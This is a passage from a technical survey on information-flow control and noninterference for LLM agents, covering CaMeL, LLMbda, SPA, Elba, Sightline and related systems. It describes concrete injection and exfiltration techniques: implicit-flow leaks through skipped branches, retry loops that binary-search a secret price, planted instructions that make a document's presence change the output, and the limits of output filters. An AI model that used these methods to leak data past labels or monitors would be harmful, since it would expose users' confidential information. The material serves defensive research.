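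A comparison within APPA gives a better estimate of how much blocking reduces task completion. With Luna, the full system completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks. It completed 56.5% without temporary branches and 35% without suggested remedies. No attacks succeeded against either reduced version, so on these tasks the branches and remedies helped the agent complete many more tasks with no measured loss of security. The tasks were designed to make labels accumulate and to require recovery, so an ordinary assistant might gain less.

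The agent can also avoid some blocks by planning ahead. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues extend FIDES with Prudentia, a planner that gives the model the current labels and each tool's policy. Such a model could write Bob's email from D2 before opening D4. For confidential data, Prudentia requires a person's approval for individual calls instead of permanently removing a document's label, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation. Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much an agent can do without human oversight, as well as how many tasks it finishes.

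Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many approval requests may start to approve them by habit, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that users may not understand what they are approving. Label creep makes both problems worse. If the assistant asks Alice for permission to send Bob a description of the building only because her notes are somewhere in the history, she learns that such warnings mean little, and the later warning about the contractor may look the same to her. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams produces a message listing the IDs of the people who would gain access, but to decide sensibly, Alice also needs to know that the restriction comes from D4.

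## Proving noninterference for programs that call a model

A proof can cover a program that calls a language model, even though nobody can verify what the model computes, if it treats the model as an arbitrary random function of the conversation it receives. As in conservative labelling, each response gets the label of the whole conversation, which keeps anything based on the contractor's quotation (D4) from Bob, however the model behaves. The proof must then show that the program attaches the right labels and preserves them through every step.

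The FIDES theorem about trusted and untrusted data covers one loop around a model, and the CaMeL paper left a formal treatment to later work. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves noninterference for every program in a small language called LLMbda, including programs that run code the model has just written. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built almost entirely from functions.

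### Conversations with labels

In LLMbda, every value has a label, and so does the program's conversation with the model. The proof works for any lattice of labels, including reader labels. Four operations act on the conversation:

- **Send** adds text to it. The conversation's new label combines its old label with the text's.
- **Receive** gets a response from the model and runs it as code. Everything that code produces is at least as restricted as the conversation. A plain answer is the simplest case, code that evaluates to itself.
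- **Fork** runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original and its label. The result keeps the label it acquired in the copy.
- **Clear** empties the conversation.

With these operations, a programmer can build the isolated second model that is built into FIDES and CaMeL. When Alice asks the assistant to email Bob about the contractor, the program forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends it the budget (D2) and the quotation, and receives a summary with the label {Alice}. The main conversation never contained either document, so its label is unchanged. Before sending the email, the program uses a fifth operation, *assert*, to check whether Bob is allowed to read the summary. He isn't, so the program stops.

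LLMbda also keeps a program-counter label, which records the data that determined which instructions are running. Inside a branch that begins "if the quotation exceeds the budget", this label is {Alice}, and every value created there is at least as restricted. The program may send, receive or clear only if the conversation's label is already at least as restrictive as the program-counter label. Code inside that branch therefore can't add a message to a conversation that Bob may read.

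### The branch not taken

Without that rule, a program could leak data through an instruction it skips. Fenton described the problem in 1974, and Denning later rewrote his example in conventional code. Suppose a program has two variables, a and b, that start as true and that anyone may read. The table shows how the program runs for two possible quotations.

| Instruction | Quotation is £450,000 | Quotation is £350,000 |
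|---|---|---|
| If the quotation exceeds £400,000, set a to false | a is false, with D4's label | Skipped: a is true and open to all |
| If a is true, set b to false | Skipped: b is true and open to all | b is false and open to all |
| If b is true, email Bob "Hello" | Bob gets an email | Bob gets nothing |

The email's text is harmless, and b is public in both runs, so a monitor that checks labels will allow the email to be sent. But Bob can tell from its arrival that the quotation is above £400,000. To prevent this, the monitor would have to restrict b because of an assignment that never ran.

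Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL blocks an email sent directly from a branch that depends on a secret, but when a branch changes a variable, CaMeL raises the variable's label only if that branch runs. In their example, an injected instruction exploits this flaw to reveal whether a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold.

Variables in LLMbda never change, but the conversation does, so it could leak a secret just as a changing variable could. Garby and colleagues tested a program that tells the model x is false, sends "Set x = true" only if a secret is true, and then asks for x. If the secret is true, LLMbda stops the program at the conditional message; otherwise, the program skips that message and finishes. Anyone who can tell whether the program finished therefore learns one bit of the secret per run, but no more.

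### How a retry loop multiplies the leak

Many security proofs allow a program to leak information through whether it finishes, because preventing this would require showing that every program finishes regardless of its secrets. The leak becomes serious if something outside the monitor keeps restarting the program.

In CaMeL, an ordinary Python loop lets the planning model try again after a failure. Each attempt starts with clean labels, although it depends on what happened in the previous one. Suppose an attacker can make each attempt compare the quotation with a different figure, so that the policy blocks the attempt only if the quotation is higher. If the quoted price is below £1,024,000, ten attempts that each halve the range would locate it to within £1,000. A later attempt could then write that price into an email as an unlabelled constant.

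CaMeL's developers acknowledge the problem and censor the error messages that pass between attempts, but Garby and colleagues point out that this gives no formal guarantee. They also found that CaMeL treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a string.

Programmers write the retry loop in LLMbda, so labels carry over from one attempt to the next. A policy violation ends the whole run, and the program can't catch the error. But the proof covers only a single run, so a service that automatically restarted stopped programs would reintroduce the leak.

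### The theorem

Let m be an observer's level. For Bob, m = {Bob}, and he sees every value whose label includes him. C₀ ~ₘ C₁ means that two conversations look the same to him, and e₀ ~ₘ e₁ means that two programs, with their data, look the same to him. Pₘ(C, e) gives the probability of each final result he might see. These probabilities can add up to less than one, because the program may run forever or stop with an error.

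Garby and colleagues prove that, for every m,

C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁ ⇒ Pₘ(C₀, e₀) ⌣ Pₘ(C₁, e₁).

The two distributions are compatible, written ⌣, if some third distribution ω with total probability at most one gives every result at least as much probability as each of them does. If two starting points differ only in data Bob may not read, he could see different things only because one of the runs failed to finish. This property is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

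Suppose a program picks one of two greetings for Bob at random. If it picks "Hello" and the quotation is above £400,000, it stops with an error.

| What Bob sees | Quotation is £350,000 | Quotation is £450,000 | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Good morning" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column dominates the other two, so the distributions are compatible. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this gives the wrong definition. In this example, that definition would compare an even split between the greetings with a 100% chance of "Good morning", and would reject a program in which the quotation affects only whether the run finishes.

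For programs that always finish, compatible distributions must be equal, so the property becomes ordinary probabilistic noninterference. For other programs, the statistical distance between the two distributions is at most the average of their probabilities of not finishing, so the guarantee is weak for a program that often fails to finish. Here the distance and the average are both 0.25.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs. It skips each computation as soon as its label excludes the observer and puts an empty value in its place. The proof combines three facts about these skipping runs:

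1. Skipping never lowers the probability of a result the observer might see, because a skipped computation can't run forever or stop the program.
2. Two starting points that look the same to the observer have the same distribution under skipping, because the computations that could differ never run.
3. The probabilities under skipping add up to at most one.

The distribution under skipping is therefore the ω that the definition requires. In the example, skipping removes the check on the quotation, so Bob always gets one of the two greetings. Smith and Alpízar used a similar argument in 2011 for a simpler language, but they cut the secret parts out of the program's text before the run. That can't work in LLMbda because the model may write part of the program during the run.

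### Relabelling in one dimension

LLMbda labels can also record whether data is trusted. Some tasks require a program to act on untrusted data, for instance by using a category the model extracted from a stranger's email as the subject of a reply. The *endorse* operation marks such a value as trusted, deliberately giving up part of the guarantee.

A second theorem limits how much endorsement can weaken the guarantee. Each label has one part for integrity (whether the data is trusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it), and *endorse* changes only the integrity part. Garby and colleagues prove that, for an observer who ignores integrity, the first theorem still holds regardless of what the program endorses or what an attacker writes in the untrusted data. Even if the model endorsed every document it received, the quotation's text would keep its reader label.

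The proof also works with the two parts swapped, so that the operation relabels confidentiality and the theorem protects integrity. If Alice used this operation to release the contractor summary to Bob, the theorem would guarantee that no untrusted text became trusted as a result, but it would not limit how much the summary reveals about the quotation.

If the program runs code built from untrusted text, the program counter is untrusted, so an *endorse* in that code has no effect. An attacker could get around this if an earlier endorsement had marked the text as trusted. Garby and colleagues suggest stamping endorsed values and refusing to endorse them again. They also suggest endorsing only values from a fixed list of n options, which would let an attacker choose at most log₂ n bits. They have not formally proved this bound.

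### What Lean checks and what it leaves out

Garby and colleagues wrote the rules of LLMbda, the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Lean checked both theorems and a third that connects them to the running software. Under the third theorem, if the model's replies follow the assumed probabilities, the interpreter's results have exactly the distribution that the rules define. The interpreter described in the proofs is the same program that calls the model.

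An operator still has to trust several things that the proofs don't cover:

- **Labels and checks.** The developer must label every data source correctly and put a check on every tool that can release data.
- **The model service.** The proofs assume that each reply depends only on the conversation the program sent. A service that carried memories from one conversation to another would break this assumption. The proofs also don't count the provider as an observer, so sending it the quotation is not a violation.
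- **Timing.** The theorems compare final results, not how long they took to arrive.
- **The match with the real system.** In LLMbda, a tool is a function inside the program, and sending money means adding a record to a list. Garby and colleagues call this a limitation, because real tools interact with outside systems. The code that contacts the model over the network is also outside the proofs.

### Results on banking tasks

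To test whether an agent can be useful under such strict rules, Garby and colleagues wrote one in LLMbda, called Randori, and ran it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Randori prompts the model for a program that would carry out the user's request. If it retried on real data, the labels from each attempt would restrict the next, so it first tests programs on mock data. When one runs without error, the model writes a final version, which runs on the real account.

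The benchmark has 16 user tasks and nine attacks on each. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs, which covered three models with three repetitions each. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack, out of 48 attempts. A dash means the paper gives no result for that combination.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
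| Randori without *endorse* | – | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | – | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | – | 18 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks off, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL with them on. But the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 20 percentage points either way. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and enforces some of those less strictly, so part of its lead over CaMeL with checks on probably comes from being more permissive.

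The security results are also weak evidence of the value of label checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that a program written for the user's task would never contain. Even with its checks off, CaMeL resisted 617 of the 622 attacks in the runs that finished. In two of the five failures, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in it. An attacker who controlled the file could then call any tool, even though the planning model never read the file.

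Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The generated program endorses the details, as it must for any payment taken from a file, and sends the money. This violates neither theorem, because no secret leaks and the program explicitly gives up integrity for those values. Without *endorse*, Randori blocks the attack but also can't make the payment the user wanted.

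These attacks are mostly attempts to make an agent act wrongly, so they hardly test confidentiality. For a document store, the evidence that Bob can't learn the quotation comes from the theorem and its assumptions.

### Checking the whole plan before it runs

LLMbda checks labels as the program runs, so it can stop an agent halfway through a task. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks the complete plan before running it. A planning model turns the user's request into a program made from six kinds of step: retrieving a saved result, calling a tool, passing text to an isolated model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Each value has a confidentiality label and an integrity label.

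Before any tool runs, the checker works out the labels of every step's inputs and result. At a condition, it checks both branches and adds the label of the tested data to everything in them. The checker rejects a plan that emails Bob only when the quotation is above £400,000, even if the quotation is lower. The program with variables a and b can't be written, because a step can't reassign a variable and variables created inside a branch disappear when the branch ends.

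SPA calls the planning model only once per request. If the checker rejects the plan, the request fails, which avoids CaMeL's retry problem. The data can still affect whether an accepted plan finishes, because SPA stops if a tool fails or returns data in the wrong format. SPA saves results for later requests only when a plan succeeds, and later planners get a description of each saved result. A missing description could therefore leak information to a later planner about the data that an earlier plan read.

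Girrens and Wang tested SPA on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. Turning on label checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% and the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero, across 949 attacks. The checker rejected about 53% of plans, usually because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped all but four of the attacks, so on this benchmark the checks stopped four more. Girrens and Wang suggest setting integrity requirements for individual arguments and allowing limited endorsement after an explicit check.

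Their tests of saved results are more relevant to an assistant with a long memory. They split the AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests need results from earlier ones. The planning model receives only a description of each saved result, while the value stays in storage with its label. With label checks on, SPA's plans retrieved the needed result 89.9% of the time when it was available, so a planner can usually find the right material without reading it.

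### Using an existing type system

Developers can also reuse existing security tools from programming-language research. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) require a model to write its programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies the kind of result it returns and the effects it may have, such as writing to a file. A developer can define a type that permits only approved operations. Haskell's type checker then rejects any generated program that attempts other operations, and the model gets another try before anything runs.

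In one test, the type allowed an agent to add a citation to a bibliography only if the record came from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. None of that agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

The type checker can't enforce reader labels by itself, because a document's label may not be known until the program runs. Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a current label for the running computation. If an agent for Alice reads the quotation, the current label becomes at least as restricted as D4's, and a later attempt to write to Bob causes an error. The type checker ensures that the generated program can use only LIO's operations, and LIO checks the labels at run time. A program can also run a second model call inside a protected block and receive the result as a sealed, labelled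 value, much as an LLMbda program does with a fork.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call a model, provided that the system type-checks all generated code before running it. The proof replaces each call to the model with ordinary code that gets a program from an arbitrary function, checks its type and runs it. The result is an ordinary program, so the existing guarantee applies. If the generated code calls the model again, the argument repeats, up to a fixed depth. The pen-and-paper proof leaves out the model's randomness, so it doesn't by itself establish the probabilistic guarantee that LLMbda has.

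Zhou and colleagues compared their system, Elba, with CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo, using four models. With policies on, Elba completed eight to ten tasks and CaMeL four to six. Elba took about three times as long, mainly because it calls the model again as it reads new data. No attack succeeded against either system even with policies off, so the standard attacks couldn't be used to test whether the policies worked.

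The researchers therefore simulated models that always obey an attacker. Whenever the data contained an injected instruction, they removed the user's task from the prompt and left only the data. The table gives each model's results over 735 attacked runs.

| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
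| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The counts of resisted attacks include 29 runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but in which the researchers found no security violation when they reviewed them by hand. The proofs assume that the model may do anything, and this test comes closer to that assumption than tests in which the model ignores most attacks on its own. The policies stopped every attack but reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%, depending on the model.

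## Removing labels for documents the model did not use

Alice asks the assistant to describe the building project while her notes on cancelling it (D3) are still in the conversation. The answer needs only the project description (D1), but conservative labelling prevents anyone except Alice from seeing the answer.

Dropping the label of D3 is safe if the notes had no effect on the answer, but we can't tell that from the answer's text. The system could regenerate the answer without the notes in the context, or keep the original answer and estimate from the model's internal calculations whether the notes influenced it. Leaving out the wrong material before regenerating makes the answer worse, whereas a wrong estimate puts the wrong label on text that may contain the secret.

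### Regenerating from fewer documents

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that regenerates the model's output. Let C be the documents in the context, V a possible set of readers, and C_V the documents in C that everyone in V may read.

1. It generates an answer y from the whole of C.
2. It tries sets of readers V that are larger than the combined label of C allows. For each one, it measures how likely the model would be to write y from C_V alone, and accepts V if the perplexity of y rises by no more than a tolerance λ.
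3. It picks one of the accepted sets and generates a new answer y′ from C_V.
4. It discards y and returns y′ with the label V.

For Alice's question, C is {D1, D3}. If D1 alone makes the description almost as likely, the system writes a new description from D1 and labels it {Alice, Bob, Carol}.

The search widens the set of readers step by step and stops widening a set once y becomes too unlikely. It finds all the widest acceptable sets if adding a document never makes y less likely, which is not always true of real models. There may be several such sets. For example, if the budget (D2) and the quotation (D4) both name the contractor, the system can answer a question about the name from D2 for {Alice, Bob} or from D4 for {Alice, Carol}.

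The test shows that a document was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it. For example, the model may have taken the contractor's name from D4 when it wrote y. Bob can still receive the name if the model takes it from D2 when it writes the new answer.

One test used 64 questions about fictional people's personal details. Each context held 14 documents with different labels, so there were about 16,000 possible combinations of labels. The search found exactly the right set for 86% of questions with both a small and a large Llama 2 model. Asking the models which documents they had used found the right set for only 2% of questions with the small model and 13% with the large one.

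The results were weaker on questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted. In 647 of 3,465 cases, the untrusted article was unnecessary. The smaller model correctly dropped the article's label in 57% of these cases and the larger one in 39%. Of the answers whose labels the system relaxed, 23% with the smaller model and 19% with the larger one had needed the removed article. These answers still had the right label, because the system had generated them without that article, but they could be wrong or incomplete.

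Siddiqui and colleagues also tested 40 short conversations with an agent, 20 of which had a label that could be relaxed. The system relaxed it in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one, and the new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the old ones. This test and the news test both used labels for trust, so only the synthetic records provide evidence about labels that resemble lists of readers. The synthetic and news results also depended heavily on λ, and the best value differed between the two datasets.

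### What the choice of documents reveals

Siddiqui and colleagues claim that the new answer depends only on documents its label permits, even if one of the removed documents contained a prompt injection. This is true of the last model call, which never receives the removed documents. But the system used y to choose which documents to remove, and the model generated y from the full context.

Suppose the assistant writes a weekly update for Alice from D1, D2 and D3 and posts it to everyone on the update's label. The table compares two versions of her notes.

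| | D3 discusses cancelling the project | D3 is about an unrelated meeting |
|---|---|---|
| First update, from all three documents | The project may not go ahead | The project is going ahead |
| Is that update nearly as likely without D3? | No | Yes |
| Label of the posted update | {Alice} | {Alice, Bob} |
| What Bob receives | Nothing | An update based on D1 and D2 |

Bob is allowed to read the same documents in both columns, but what he receives differs, so the system violates noninterference. The leak is an implicit flow because no text from D3 reaches Bob, but he can infer from the missing update that something he can't read changed the answer. The choice of which labels to keep can reveal more when there are many labels. If an observer could see which of the 14 documents in the synthetic test the system had kept, each answer could reveal up to 14 bits.

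Bob could also provoke the leak by adding a sentence to the budget that tells the assistant to write in French if any document mentions cancellation. If the notes mention it, the first update is in French. That update becomes very unlikely once the system removes D3, so its label stays {Alice}. Bob learns that the notes mention cancellation because he doesn't receive an update, and he could plant a different condition the next week.

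The retriever can also leak information, as it does with post-filtering. D3 may have displaced D1 from the search results, and removing D3 afterwards does not bring D1 back. A system that regenerates the answer for Bob should therefore also repeat the search using only documents that both he and Alice may read.

Both leaks disappear if Alice names the audience before the pipeline reads anything restricted. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the pipeline then doesn't need to search for a label, because the retriever can leave out documents the audience may not read. Their method is meant for text whose later use is unknown, such as a cached answer or an email that someone may forward.

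Another solution is secure multi-execution, an older technique that they compare with their own. It runs a program once for each security level, giving each run only the data that level may see. Applied to the weekly update, it would always send Bob a version based on D1 and D2, whatever the notes contained. Bob might then read that the project is going ahead when Alice knows it may not. Noninterference requires this, since withholding the update or wording it more cautiously because of her notes would give Bob information about them. To avoid misleading Bob, Alice has to decide to tell him something, which is a declassification.

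### Estimating influence without regenerating

Other methods keep the original answer and look for evidence that a document influenced it. They may remove the document, change it slightly, or examine the model's attention, which determines how strongly the model draws on each earlier part of the text.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that examines an agent's logs after a run. It builds a graph of where each piece of data came from, including data that an earlier session saved to memory. When a tool call could have sent data out, NeuroTaint searches the call for text from the source, including paraphrases. If it finds none, it removes or replaces the source and checks whether the agent would still have made the call. This can catch a call that a document triggered even if none of the document's text appears in it.

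On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score was 0.928, against 0.522 for a version of FIDES, which relies on labels and known tool paths. In the paper's examples, FIDES missed a planted search result that changed which tool the agent called, and a confidential forecast that an earlier session had saved to memory. The team built the benchmark around such cases, which probably favours NeuroTaint. NeuroTaint is useful for investigating an incident, but it runs too late to stop the email to Bob.

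Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure sensitivity to small changes. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, considers random noise U with variance τ in the vectors that represent part of the prompt. The flow from that part is the mutual information I(U; Y), the amount that the model's next word Y reveals about the noise. It is zero if the noise has no effect on Y. Calculating it exactly would be impractical, so they prove an upper bound:

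I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ).

On the right, I is the identity matrix, and M records how strongly noise in each direction changes the probabilities of the next word. The error term o(τ) shrinks faster than τ as the noise gets smaller. In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction for a hiring assistant to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from that instruction and 27 bits from the employer's criteria.

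Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall on three agent benchmarks. They also use the method to pick out passages for a small model to judge, and that model matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 at less than one eightieth of the cost. They argue that noninterference is too strong a goal for language models, because any word in the prompt may slightly affect any later word. However, their bound covers only tiny changes to the vectors for the notes Alice actually wrote, whereas noninterference compares those notes with every other version she might have written.

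### What attention can establish

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what can be proved from attention. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions.

Each layer has several attention heads. At position t, a head gives every earlier position i a weight a_ti. The weights add up to one, and the head combines a value from each position in proportion to its weight. Text at an earlier position s can change the result in two ways: by changing the value it contributes or by changing the weights themselves. For a small change, both effects are proportional to a_ts. Xu and colleagues therefore prove that

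‖∂o_t/∂h_s‖ ≤ a_ts · c_ts,

where o_t is the head's output, h_s is what it reads at position s, and c_ts depends on the model's parameters and the current text. The left-hand side is the rate at which the output changes as h_s changes.

Xu and colleagues then follow these effects through all the layers, including routes where one position reads the notes and a later position reads that position. If no route of non-zero attention leads from the notes to the answer, a small change to the notes has no first-order effect on the answer. They summarise this as "no reading, no flow", and they checked the proof in Lean.

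In practice, the theorem rarely justifies removing a document's label, because ordinary attention gives every position it can see a nonzero weight. The theorem also doesn't cover models that move information between positions by other means, as some newer hybrid designs do. To remove a label, a system would have to treat weak evidence of influence as evidence of no influence. Xu and colleagues prove that this can fail for each common kind of evidence.

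An answer can depend on what a document does not contain, even when the model gives that document almost no attention. For example, a head might attend strongly to Alice's notes only if they mention redundancies. If they don't, the head gives them very little weight and the model reports no staffing risks. If they did, the head would attend to them almost exclusively and the answer would change. In the simple example in the proof, the attention weight is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the recorded text, but changing the text flips the output.

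Gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, so they can be small even when a confident answer depends on the document. If Alice asks whether the quotation is within the budget, the model may answer "No" with a probability close to one. Slightly changing the representation of £450,000 then has almost no effect, although a quotation of £350,000 would reverse the answer. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the gradient that contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen word. A similar factor limits the estimates of Geometric Information Flow. Confident answers are common. For one in five outputs in their data, Qwen3-8B assigned less than 1% of the probability to other words.

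Label removal can fail when two documents contain the same fact. If the contractor's price appears in D4 and in a note that only Alice may read, removing either document leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the price. A system that tests them one at a time would therefore drop both labels. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this mistake by regenerating the answer from the documents that remain. If those documents include neither D4 nor the note, the new answer can't copy the price from either.

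A document can also receive heavy attention without influencing the output, because one attention head may cancel what another passes on. Keeping that document's label is unnecessary but doesn't cause a leak.

### Learning which attention matters

Xu and colleagues' system, Sightline, runs the model once over a recorded prompt and answer. For each attention head, it measures the average and highest attention from the answer to each input, along with the input's share of all attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per input. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples turns these numbers into a score for how likely the answer is to have used the input. Sightline removes the labels of inputs that score below a threshold.

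The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any score. Xu and colleagues test Sightline on programs from public code repositories, grouping each repository with its copies into a family. From each of n families, they draw one true flow, which is an input that did reach the output. For a target miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these n flows' scores, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

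With 999 families and a 1% target, for example, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new family is similar enough to the others that its flow is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. A poor scoring method satisfies the same bound, but its threshold has to be so low that it removes few unnecessary labels.

Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on one collection of programs and tested it on another, which contained 2,103 repository families not used in training. The test had 4,918 input-output pairs for each of four models. Running the real programs would have required their users and accounts, so a language model generated plausible inputs from the surrounding code. Three other language models then labeled which inputs each output visibly used.

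They calibrated each method on half of the families, with a 1% target, and tested it on the rest. The table shows the percentage of unused inputs whose labels each method removed.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 65.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 43.9 |
| RTBAS | 29.4 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 26.8 |
| AT2 (attention) | 15.2 | 18.1 | 37.7 | 1.1 |
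| AttnTrace (attention) | 26.8 | 22.4 | 21.8 | 25.4 |
| Removing one input at a time | 14.1 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 13.2 |
| Geometric Information Flow, 32 tokens | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 12.1 |

RTBAS, an earlier defence, uses attention to screen an agent's dependencies. In this comparison, a small neural network took attention weights combined with gradients as input. All the methods missed about 1% of true flows, the rate they were calibrated to miss. When Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline on the older collection instead, it still removed 43.8% to 60.1% of the unnecessary labels.

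The low scores for Geometric Information Flow conflict with the results of Štorek and colleagues, who report that it consistently beat attention-based methods. Confident outputs explain part of the difference. On the most confident fifth of outputs, the method's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a used input above an unused one) was 62.5% to 75.3%, compared with 90.9% to 96.0% for Sightline. The benchmarks also differ, and each team tested the competing methods itself and found that its own performed best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

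Only 12% to 14% of the inputs were unused, so Sightline removed the labels of roughly 5% to 9% of all inputs. A pipeline that retrieves ten chunks and needs two would benefit more, but this test didn't measure that. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, which is closer to an assistant's workload, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels from a Qwen3-8B agent's tool calls with a 5% target. A policy against untrusted data still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

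Sightline is also fast, taking 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. For a closed model, whose attention is unavailable, an open model can process the recorded text instead. Across the 12 pairings tested, this substitution changed accuracy by −4.2 to +3.2 points.

### A miss rate is not noninterference

The 1% target limits the average share of flows that Sightline misses, but not the risk for a particular document, so the system could miss the same use of Alice's notes every time she asks the same question. The miss rate can also be much higher than average for some kinds of output. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-8B with a 5% target, Sightline missed 10.1% of the flows in the most confident fifth of outputs, where a short answer such as "No, it's too expensive" would probably fall. Calibrating each fifth separately, with a 1% target, kept the miss rate below 1% in all of them, but a firm can't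 calibrate separately for every secret.

The definition of a flow is also narrower than noninterference, because the three labelling models looked only for inputs that the output visibly reflected. An answer that doesn't mention redundancies may not visibly reflect Alice's notes, even though it would have mentioned them if the notes had. A system with no misses by this standard could still let Bob learn something about D3. Removing a label only when a document seems unused also creates the same leak as regeneration, because the document then affects whether Bob receives the answer.

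The 1% bound assumes that new calls resemble the calibration calls, but an adversary such as Bob can write a shared document that makes them different. He might tell the assistant to encode the quotation in the number of sentences it writes, a use of data that ordinary programs are unlikely to contain. Sightline might still detect it, but the bound would no longer apply. The attacks in the AgentDojo test were meant to control the agent, and Xu and colleagues did not test any designed to make Sightline's score wrong. By contrast, the proof for conservative labelling holds for any document and any model behaviour.

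Small miss rates also add up over a long task. Suppose the assistant reads the quotation, summarises it, and then rewrites the summary repeatedly, using 20 model calls in all. Each call passes on something derived from D4, so each contains one true flow. If Sightline misses each flow with a probability of 1% and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

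A single miss is enough to lose D4's label, because later calls receive text that no longer carries it. If five restricted documents flowed through each call, there would be 100 chances to miss, and the probability of at least one miss would be about 63%. Misses on similar text are probably not independent, but if each call has a miss rate of at most 1%, the probability of a miss in 20 calls can't exceed 20%, however the misses are related.

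A firm could aim for a 1% risk over the whole task by setting the target for each call to 0.05%. But with fewer than 1,999 calibration families, k would then be zero and Sightline would remove no labels. Xu and colleagues had about 1,000 families for calibration in their main test.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the mechanism that propagates labels in the trusted base. A system that keeps the original answer and lets Sightline remove labels therefore has to trust a learned score. A designer can avoid this by using the score only to suggest which documents to leave out, and regenerating the answer without them. If Sightline wrongly judges that the answer about the contractor didn't use D4, the new answer will lack the price instead of revealing it to Bob under the wrong label. Alice would still need to choose the audience in advance so that D4's contents don't affect whether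 Bob gets an answer.

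## Filtering answers for protected content

Suppose Bob needs to know when the building work starts, and the only document with the date is the contractor's quotation (D4), which he isn't allowed to read. Pre-filtering hides all of D4 from him, and conservative labelling withholds any answer based on it. A firm that wants him to have the date could let a model read D4 and remove the price before he sees anything.

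The firm can remove the price before the answering model reads D4 or after it writes the answer. A redactor deletes the price from D4 first, so nothing Bob types can extract it from the model. An output filter lets the model read all of D4 and inspects the finished answer, so the filter has to recognise the price however the model expresses it.

### Why a filter on meaning can't be complete

An output filter can check an answer's form or its meaning. A short program can check form exactly by searching for a pattern, such as "450,000" for a contractor's price. Checking whether the answer conveys that price in any wording usually relies on another language model. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a check on meaning can't catch every disclosure if the reader can undo a transformation the filter doesn't know about. They were mainly concerned with harmful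 content such as malware, but the argument applies equally to the contractor's price.

Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts of up to n tokens, and let P be the texts the filter permits. The filter passes a text in P unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. The argument has two premises:

- **Invariance.** Let g be a reversible transformation, such as a translation or a cipher. If the filter must block a text x, it must also block g(x) for any reader who can undo g, because that reader learns the same thing from both.
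- **Capability.** The model can apply g to its own output when a user asks it to.

By the theorem, if the filter has no information about which transformations the reader can undo, then P is either empty or the whole of Σⁿ, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

1. Suppose the filter permits some text p and blocks some text s.
2. At least one reversible transformation turns s into p, for example the one that swaps these two texts and leaves all others alone.
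3. The model could therefore have produced p by transforming s, and the reader might know how to reverse it.
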